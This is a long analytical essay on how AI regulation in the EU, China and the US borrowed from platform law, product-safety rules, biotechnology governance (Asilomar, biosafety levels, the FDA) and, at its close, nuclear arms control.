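In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. It puts the heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, which must look for "systemic risks" in their own services. At first, the DSA's effect on the AI Act was mostly that the Commission left things out of it. The Commission considered banning AI that targets voters with tailored messages, but left this to the DSA, which it had proposed four months before the AI Act. Partly for the same reason, the Commission also left AI in election campaigns off the AI Act's high-risk list.

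OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still working on the proposal. The product-safety template depends on knowing what a product is for. A lift has one purpose, but people use the model behind ChatGPT to write essays, software and medical advice. So in the final negotiations of late 2023, legislators wrote a separate chapter for such models, with a higher tier for those posing "systemic risk". The phrase comes from banking regulation, but the nearest precedent was the DSA.

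| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population | A presumption above 10²⁵ computing operations in training; the Commission can also designate models on other grounds |
| Assessment | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect; covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, health and minors | Tests of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave, and an assessment of systemic risks at EU level; no annual cycle |
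| Mitigation | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing how a platform recommends posts | Measures against the systemic risks, and protection of the model against theft and attack |
| Audit | An independent audit every year, at the platform's expense | None required; the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| Penalty | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

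Under both laws, the regulator picks out the largest companies, makes them study the harm they might do to society, and judges their response. The laws measure size differently because legislators were worried about how many people a platform reaches, but about what a model might be able to do. A model can therefore qualify before it has any users, while a platform with simple technology qualifies if its reach is large enough.

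Some details tie the AI Act directly to platform law. One of the other grounds for designating a model is that at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The same number is part of the test for a "gatekeeper" in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition law for large platforms. Under the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties if the platform manages its risks under the DSA, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

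These links prove that legislators borrowed, but the dates make it almost impossible that they learned from results. The systemic-risk duties first applied to platforms in late August 2023, and negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. The platforms did not publish their first risk assessments and audits until November 2024, when the AI Act was already law, so nobody in 2023 could have known whether such duties reduced harm. Legislators inherited an available arrangement that looked suitable.

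Politics explains the missing audit better than learning does. Given the same dates, legislators had no platform audits to judge, so they could not have dropped the requirement because such audits had failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were asking for codes of conduct for the most capable models instead of binding technical duties, and the agreed text was a compromise. The AI Act's rules for models also omit the DSA's right of access for outside researchers. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 partly filled the gap by calling for companies to use independent evaluators in many cases.

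European lawmakers probably did learn from the GDPR about who should enforce digital rules. Under the GDPR, the regulator of the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead, and for many of the largest technology companies that country is Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2021 that the Irish regulator had left 98% of its major cross-border cases unresolved. The Commission's 2020 GDPR review had also called for better handling of such cases. The Commission originally proposed that national regulators take the lead under the DSA as well, but national governments insisted that the Commission alone enforce the systemic-risk duties. The AI Act then made the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

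For the DSA, this meets both the performance and design tests, because critics had measured the old arrangement's results and legislators changed the part that had failed. The AI Act is a less certain case, because central enforcement would have made sense even without the Irish experience. Only a few developers build the largest models, and even fewer officials understand them.

### Did anyone check the older rules?

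The European Commission compared alternatives before choosing the product-safety procedure for AI. Its impact assessment considered a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and requirements for all AI whatever the risk. It also considered using conformity assessment only where AI threatened safety. For systems that threatened people's rights, developers would have had to supply documentation and users would have had more duties to manage risk. The Commission rejected this last option because existing rights law already bound the users of AI but left gaps in what developers had to do. This is a reasonable argument about which cases the old laws covered, but it doesn't address whether CE marking protects anyone from discrimination.

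The assessment went through two rounds of review inside the Commission, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Opinion* on the second version was positive. That review tested the quality of the case for the AI Act. The fullest recent examination of the product framework came too late to influence the proposal. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) appeared in November, nineteen months after the proposal. By then the framework covered 23 laws, and the evaluators judged it effective. But they measured it against four specific objectives, which concerned making product laws consistent and conformity assessment credible, and none of them was to reduce injuries.

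They also identified two weaknesses that matter for AI. The framework focuses on when a product goes on sale, although digital products can change afterwards. Its effectiveness may also depend on outside factors, "such as the prompt delivery of standards".

The AI Act dealt with the first problem. Developers must monitor their systems after sale and repeat the assessment if they change a system substantially, except for changes they planned and documented in advance. The Commission had proposed this before the evaluation appeared, and noted that it was in line with an idea the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed in 2019 for medical software. The second problem remained. In 2021 the Commission assumed that many standards could be ready within three or four years, about when companies would need them. Legislators had the evaluators' warning for more than a year before they finished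 the Act, but they still set starting dates that did not depend on the standards being ready.

The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) criticised the Commission's treatment of costs. He argued that an average smaller company, with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, would lose 40% of its profit, or about €400,000, to the required quality management system. He said the Commission had made a similar mistake with the GDPR, when it estimated what companies would save from having one law across the EU but not what they would spend to comply. That claim is specific enough for others to check. But Voss was already a prominent critic of the GDPR, so the comparison may reflect a view he held before he considered AI.

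### Stopping the clock

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for harmonised standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, five and a half years after the Commission predicted that the standards would take three or four. The others are still in development.

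Political pressure was growing at the same time. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's weak competitiveness, in which he counted about a hundred EU laws focused on technology and criticised both the GDPR and the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be none. But four months later the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set out a delay. It would postpone most of the rules for systems that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loans until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025).

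The Commission's original version would have started the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case that never happened. This would have corrected the Act's dependence on standards that might not arrive. Parliament and the Council preferred the certainty of fixed dates. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and it became law on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Rules for free-standing systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028.

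The European Parliament and Council explained the changes as a lesson from experience. They wrote that late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". For the high-risk rules, this experience came only from preparing to comply. The rules had never applied, so nobody had seen whether they made hiring software fairer. Legislators had more experience to draw on for staff training, because the Act had required organisations since February 2025 to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. After hearing that this requirement did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies, they replaced it with a duty to support such training.

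Legislators also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the AI Act's main procedure and into the separate machinery law, which the Commission must now update with equivalent requirements for AI. For other products, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where another product law gives equal protection. In 2021 the Commission had expected a single law across sectors to prevent overlaps and inconsistencies, but five years later legislators were removing overlaps that the law had helped create.

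Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. That is close to the truth for a company selling hiring software, since most of its future duties are the same. The criticism is less fair to the omnibus as a whole, which also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Those bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, come from experience with AI itself, because they respond to the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption.

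The omnibus also tied the AI Act more closely to platform law. Where an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or is large enough to count as one, the Commission will first look at the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits that the DSA requires. The provision could affect large chatbots. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. A chatbot that qualified would have to undergo an annual independent audit, which legislators had left out of the AI Act.

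The delay probably combined instrumental and political learning. The standards missed their August 2025 deadline, which gave the Commission a good practical reason to change its mind after July. Late standards would justify a delay even without worries about competitiveness, but they don't explain the wider campaign of simplification. The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR and other digital laws on the day it proposed the delay. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that these changes were still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

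### China's registry

Chinese AI law consists of short rules that refer back to one another. Their most durable feature is a registry of algorithms run by the country's internet regulator.

The registry began with the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. These apply to services that decide which videos people see, which products they find or which orders a delivery rider receives. They let users turn off personalised recommendations and forbid companies from using algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. A company whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must also file details of its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch, including an assessment of its own security. In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

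The phrase about public opinion came from 2018 rules that required blogs, forums, chat groups and live-streaming services to assess their own security if they could influence opinion or help people to organise. The trigger for China's registry is therefore a test that officials designed to control social media.

The rules on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023, required companies to file with the same registry. They also extended the filing requirement to firms that supply the technology behind a service, and required labels on synthetic content that could mislead people. Rules on online audio and video that took effect in 2020 had already required labels. The regulator and two ministries adopted the synthetic media rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules covered programs that write text and hold conversations, so they already applied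 to chatbots, but officials had written them mainly with fake images, voices and videos in mind.

In April 2023 the regulator published draft measures for generative AI. The final measures, in force since August 2023, again require companies to file in the registry if their services could influence public opinion, and they take their rule on labelling images and videos from the synthetic media rules. In practice, registration became more demanding, because a company offering a chatbot to the public now needs a separate approval, for which it must test what the chatbot writes. Under guidance issued in early 2024, which later became a national standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.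 By the end of 2024 the regulator had approved 302 generative AI services.

China has since added to these rules. Since September 2025, AI-generated content must carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data, and platforms must check for the hidden labels when users post content. Companies must describe their labelling when they file in the registry. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI. The regulator also consulted until late January 2026 on draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Companies would have to file in the same registry and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025.

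Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced the history of these rules, sees the registry as a tool that officials built once and then reused, gaining expertise with each new rule. The revisions provide some support for this view. A label applied only by the program that made a synthetic video could easily disappear when people copied and reposted the video, so the 2025 rules required platforms to check. The 2023 draft had required everything a chatbot wrote to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. After companies and legal scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

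But the second of these changes came from what officials learned about chatbots when a draft was discussed, so it does not show whether the registry had worked for news feeds. In November 2024, the regulator began a campaign against manipulated trending lists, unfair pricing by algorithm and harsh delivery schedules, all of which the 2022 rules had covered for more than two years. This suggests that the registry had not worked well enough. Officials may have discussed this record in detail when they repeatedly extended the registry, but the regulator does not publish evaluations that would show whether they did.

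Chinese regulators could also have arrived at the tests for chatbots without learning anything from the registry. A description of a recommendation algorithm tells an official roughly what it does, but a description of a language model reveals very little about what it will write, so anyone who wanted to control a chatbot's political content would have decided to test it. Overall, China's AI rules inherited the registry and its trigger, and the later additions, particularly on labels, show some instrumental learning.

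### Is reusing a tested template a kind of learning?

A European official could object that this account gives too little credit to experience. The EU kept its product framework for decades and extended it to more than twenty sectors because it worked. Officials who reuse a framework they have found reliable have learned from experience, even if they didn't first write a report on its performance. Those who work with CE marking every day may know its strengths so well that they see no need to cite them.

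The objection is persuasive where the new use resembles the old ones. If AI controls the brakes of a lift, the danger is still that somebody gets hurt, and the same manufacturers and inspectors are involved, so the framework's record is relevant evidence. It is much less relevant to software that ranks job applicants, because CE marking has no comparable record of preventing discrimination. The objection fails completely for the systemic-risk duties, which had produced no results when the AI Act's negotiators borrowed them. The Chinese case falls in between, because officials had been running the algorithm registry for seventeen months when the generative AI measures took effect.

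If officials reuse a familiar template because it works, evidence that part of it works badly should change how they use it. British and European officials knew case-by-case risk assessment well when they applied it to GM crops, but they kept its known fault. Similarly, the evaluators' warning about standards did not change the AI Act's dates. Legislators postponed those dates in 2026 after the AI Act ran into difficulties of its own, which they might have avoided by learning from earlier problems with the framework.

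China's method gives officials more chances to make such corrections, because each rule is short and the next one follows within a year or two. It also leaves outsiders with little evidence of why officials made each correction. The EU publishes its assessments, evaluations and reasons, so anyone can check what its officials knew and when, but a mistake in a large statute can take years to fix.

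## Did biotechnology's history shape AI policy?

Legislators in Brussels and regulators in Beijing built their AI rules largely from existing laws. Biotechnology instead entered the debate through AI researchers and companies, because many of them admire how molecular biologists handled an alarming new technique in the 1970s. In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that people who think about new technologies tend to fix on a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project or the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. They also think scientists played a smaller part in the Asilomar story than most people suppose.

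### A pause on two kinds of experiment

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use constantly and that lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off that part of the work because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

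Others soon moved ahead with the technique. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They advised caution, but not a halt, for experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and said that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

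About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should continue with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. One practical reason for caution was a warning from the few lawyers present that less sympathetic people "would step in" if the scientists did not take the lead (Michigan Public, 2025).

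In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines based largely on these recommendations. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 was standard laboratory practice, and P2 added a few precautions, such as not creating aerosols. P3 put the whole laboratory under negative pressure, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 required measures such as airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving.

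A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, applied to the bacteria themselves. EK1 required a standard strain that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to check the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

Members of Congress proposed several laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but Congress passed none of them. The NIH's guidelines worked without a law because the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. The NIH had also planned to amend the guidelines as evidence came in. Within a few years researchers had found little sign of danger, and the NIH relaxed the rules for most experiments.

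### The people who were not at Asilomar

The organisers deliberately limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. An international treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month later, but it has no means of verification. According to NC State, critics also objected that the public, ethicists and policymakers had little or no part in the meeting.

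Private companies turned out to be the most important omission, because the NIH had no grants to withhold from them. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of biotechnology around Boston, reports that companies soon accounted for at least 95% of the technique's use. Local governments provided much of the control over these companies.

In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. The city suspended all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board met twice a week that autumn, and scientists from Harvard and MIT had to explain their research to it. In February 1977 the city council unanimously passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH's rules by adding a local biohazards committee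 and regular inspections. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had rules of their own.

Companies came to see advantages in these rules, which made it easier to predict where they could build and what the neighbours would accept. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge while the company was seeking the city's permission to expand. Biogen's president ended up sampling water from the sewers and answering officials' questions, neither of which federal guidelines would have required.

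Historians and scientists disagreed about this record on Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it a "remarkable success story" and say that even companies without NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily. This overstates how voluntary compliance was in the Boston area, where a company in Cambridge also had to follow the city's rules. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is less its rules than the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which later generations have treated as a model.

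The anniversary summit corrected some of the original meeting's omissions, including in whom it invited. According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, a broader group discussed biological weapons, AI, and the use of engineered organisms outside conventional containment. The participants produced 27 "entreaties" on governing biotechnology, which Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. No grant conditions or ordinances enforce the entreaties.

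### From Asilomar to the pause letter

AI researchers first met at Asilomar in 2009 to discuss the long-term effects of their work, and chose the place partly for its history. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held a larger meeting there. Participants adopted 23 "Asilomar AI Principles", each of which at least 90% of them supported.

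Some of the principles concern human values and an arms race in autonomous weapons, the kinds of subject that the biologists had avoided in 1975. The institute had already published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, so it had little need of biology's history to include that subject, though the choice of subjects could still be a deliberate correction of the 1975 agenda.

The biologists' recommendations became working rules within sixteen months because the NIH made them a condition of its grants. No funder or agency did the same for the AI principles. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but in a non-binding resolution. Under one principle, developers were to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Its supporters included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, whose companies were soon competing fiercely. The organisers emulated the biologists'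 meeting, borrowing its famous name and format but not the funding condition that had made its recommendations effective.

In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Like Berg's plan, this would have paused only the riskiest work and given experts time to agree on safety rules. However, the link to recombinant DNA is indirect. The letter quoted the 2017 principles, but its examples of technologies that society had already paused were human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and research that makes viruses more dangerous.

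The two letters differed most in what their signers would have to give up. Berg and his colleagues asked their peers to give up experiments that they wanted to do themselves, and Berg had already given some up. Most of the 2023 signers were not training the largest models, so they had no work to pause. Elon Musk, who had the means to train one, signed the letter and founded the AI company xAI in the same month.

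The later letter allowed for the failure of a voluntary pause by calling for one that outsiders could verify and that governments would impose if companies did not agree. Nothing in the letter ties these provisions to biology. They would be a sensible lesson from 1974, when a single funder had unusual influence over the people it was asking to wait, but anyone who had watched AI companies compete could have reached the same conclusion. No leading company paused and no government stepped in. This is again emulation, though this time of the procedure as well as the name.

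Anthropic came closer to Berg's example in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It gave up something it wanted, at least for a time, but it held back only the release, while biologists in 1974 put off the experiments themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation to slow it down. Amodei began his career as a biologist, but the reason he gives for slowing down is how fast AI is now advancing, so this is not evidence of a lesson from Asilomar.

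### Two ladders

Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" are the clearest case of an AI company openly borrowing from biology. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said it had modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the NIH set out the four biosafety levels in 1984, and these closely resemble the earlier P1 to P4 containment levels.

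| Step | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill; standard laboratory practice | Systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program; no special safeguards |
| 2 | Microbes that pose a moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella*; limited access, and safety cabinets for work that may create aerosols | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more use to an attacker than a search engine; safety tests and basic security |
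| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium; controlled airflow and two sets of doors | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on their own to a limited degree; much stronger security, and proof that experts cannot easily misuse the model |
| 4 | Often fatal microbes with no vaccine or treatment, such as the Marburg virus; sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply | Left for later |

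The first three biosafety levels match Anthropic's first three AI Safety Levels well, since both systems require stricter precautions as the hazard grows. The systems differ at the top because biologists already knew of microbes that belonged there, while Anthropic was trying to write rules for models that nobody had built.

A laboratory can usually look up the right precautions for a known microbe, whereas an AI company has to find out what each new model can do. Biosafety levels are also meant to keep microbes inside the laboratory, but an AI company makes its money by giving millions of people access to its model. Anthropic therefore needed one set of safeguards to prevent theft of the model, which is a kind of containment, and another to prevent misuse by customers, for which biosafety offers little guidance.

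Anthropic might have found the EK scale more useful, since it dealt with newly made organisms of uncertain danger. Weakened bacteria were a precaution in case the laboratory's physical containment failed. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model trained without the most dangerous material, so that a stolen copy would be less useful.

Anthropic's AI safety levels originally described both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 the company redefined them to describe only safeguards. This made them more like biosafety levels, which describe the laboratory, while a separate scale of "risk groups" describes the microbes. However, Anthropic's stated reason was that it could then match safeguards to particular abilities, which is a lesson about AI rather than biology.

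Anthropic first put its third level into effect in May 2025. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) thought that the lower levels had worked, because having to meet the third level had led it to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers, but that the higher levels had not. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

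Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the old levels as names for the safeguards on existing models, but drops them for future models because a fixed list of controls is "overly rigid". It calls instead for a strong argument that a model is safe. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow those industry-wide measures on its own.

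The NIH and Anthropic both loosened their rules after a few years, but for nearly opposite reasons. By 1980, biologists could point to thousands of experiments conducted without incident. Anthropic had no such evidence of safety. It loosened its rules partly because it could not tell from its tests how dangerous its models were, and partly because its competitors had not made the same commitments.

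Anthropic borrowed biotechnology's ladder of safety levels without the enforcement behind it. A university that ignored the NIH's guidelines could lose its grants, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes also face federal registration, inspections and criminal penalties. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. But its board can change the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up to represent the public interest. California has since added some outside enforcement through its frontier AI law, which lets the state seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework.

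The AI Safety Levels began as emulation. Anthropic took a respected structure from biology, and its 2026 review doesn't discuss how well that structure has prevented accidents there. The record includes a 2004 case in which the SARS virus infected researchers at an institute in Beijing after staff used inadequately inactivated virus outside the high-containment laboratory. The later rewrite was instrumental learning, since Anthropic examined how its own rules had performed and changed the parts that failed, but the lessons came from two and a half years of testing AI.

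### Leaving it to existing agencies

By the 1980s companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products, but the existing guidelines covered only laboratory work. The Reagan administration responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework relied on existing laws and agencies, chiefly the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and divided products among them. Its principle was that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics and use rather than by how it was made. Europe soon took the opposite approach and wrote separate rules for genetically modified organisms.

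If a maize plant is engineered to produce its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture assesses whether it could harm other plants, the EPA regulates the insecticide as a pesticide, and the FDA oversees the safety of the food. The framework got its legal force from the older statutes. For example, a company cannot sell a new pesticide until the EPA registers it.

Many products reached the market under this arrangement, but the old statutes did not always fit new products. The Department of Agriculture's authority rested on its power over plant pests. In 2016 it concluded that it could not regulate a gene-edited mushroom that browned more slowly, because the mushroom contained no DNA from a pest. The FDA reviewed a fast-growing salmon under its rules for animal drugs and approved it in 2015, about twenty years after the company first approached the agency.

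*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) draws on biotechnology, commercial flight and the internet to examine whether existing authorities can handle at least some of the risks of AI. Governments have often acted as though they can. In March 2023 a British government white paper left AI to existing regulators, and in April four American agencies declared that AI was not exempt from the laws they enforced. President Biden's executive order that October gave existing departments a long list of tasks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

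All of these decisions can be explained without biotechnology. A government that can't pass a new statute, or doesn't want one, still has its existing agencies, so the resemblance to the 1986 framework is weak evidence that policymakers learned from it. Inheritance is the best explanation, though governments inherited the agencies and their powers rather than the framework itself.

Those powers apply unevenly to AI. A company that sells software for detecting tumours on scans has to satisfy the FDA, which has cleared more than a thousand devices that use AI. The general-purpose model behind a chatbot, much like the mushroom, has no obvious regulator. This gap was predictable from the framework's record.

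AI law has also departed from the framework's central principle, that regulation should depend on a product's characteristics rather than on how it was made. The EU and California both identify the most advanced models partly by how much computing power developers used to train them. Legislators can defend this choice, because computing power is a rough guide to a model's ability and regulators can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do.

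### An FDA for AI

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. After laboratory and animal studies, the company needs the agency's consent to test the drug on people. It runs small trials mainly to check for harm, and larger ones to compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. It then applies for approval for a particular use, and must keep reporting side effects once the drug is on sale.

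Congress built the FDA's drug approval system after disasters. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and a 1938 law required evidence that new drugs were safe. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, a 1962 law also required proof of effectiveness and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

Gary Marcus, a witness at the Senate hearing of May 2023, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed AI widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined the comparison more closely in *Mission critical* (2023), published just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The report surveyed the regulation of medicines, food, transport, finance and energy. It found "no perfect analogue for AI", but argued that regulation in such fields helps innovation because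 people can trust the products.

That December the institute published *Safe before sale*, a study of the FDA by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They attributed the agency's strength to its power to demand information throughout a product's development and to the rule that puts the burden of proof on the company. They proposed similar checkpoints for the most advanced general-purpose models, during development and before release. Their study passes the performance test because they asked what made an existing regulator effective and based their proposal on the answer.

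One objection is that general-purpose models would fit the FDA's procedure as badly as they fitted the EU's product-safety template, because the FDA approves a drug for a stated purpose, such as lowering blood pressure. Regulators could only check a model for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before approving it. Those checks would still be useful, but they would be narrower than the FDA's judgment, which weighs a drug's harms against its benefits for a given group of patients.

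Others object to the delay. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had also seen one. Delay may be a bigger problem for AI. A drug doesn't change during a five-year trial, but by the time Anthropic finished its laboratory studies, it had already surpassed the models it was studying. An FDA for AI would therefore have to rely on much faster tests, which Anthropic found inconclusive.

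The analogy reached the White House in 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on 6 May that companies might release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

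The draft order was much weaker than the comparison suggested. Tech Policy Press notes that it left participation up to developers, and that its one mandatory provision targeted people who used AI to break into computers. Trump called off the signing about an hour beforehand, worried that even this might slow innovation. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* reported that the order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, stressed that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme.

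A month later, another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was blunter: "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said in an interview that PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) summarises. He argued that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would hold back progress. This is a fair worry about any licensing system, but his argument is a prediction about AI companies, not evidence of how the FDA has performed.

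Other officials opposed Hassett's proposal and it came to nothing, but the draft order had never included the FDA's essential power, which is to keep a product off the market until its maker proves it safe and effective. The White House's analogy to the FDA was therefore mostly symbolic, rather than a lesson that was learned and then blocked. The Ada Lovelace Institute did draw lessons from the FDA, but it could not enact them. Bills in Congress that would require approval before release have come closer to creating a power like the FDA's, but none has passed.

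The government did use a power to stop products that summer, but without the procedure that makes the FDA's decisions predictable. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos, and it delayed the launch of an OpenAI model. The FDA tells drug companies in advance what evidence it wants and publishes reviews of the drugs it approves. By contrast, officials had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not made it public, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

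By then another model had gained support in Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, said the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

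## Did nuclear arms control shape plans for international AI control?

A national regulator like the FDA has little power over a foreign company that stays out of its market, so people who want limits on AI to apply everywhere have looked for an international precedent. Most have settled on nuclear weapons. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* mentions a statement by hundreds of experts that treated controlling AI as equal in importance to preventing nuclear war. Such comparisons are easy to find, but it is much harder to find a treaty, agency or rule for AI whose design was changed by experience with nuclear weapons.

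### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by advisers to the US State Department, proposed a way to stop countries from using civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. The advisers doubted that inspections alone would work, because the same plant could serve either purpose and inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. They proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any uranium enrichment plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

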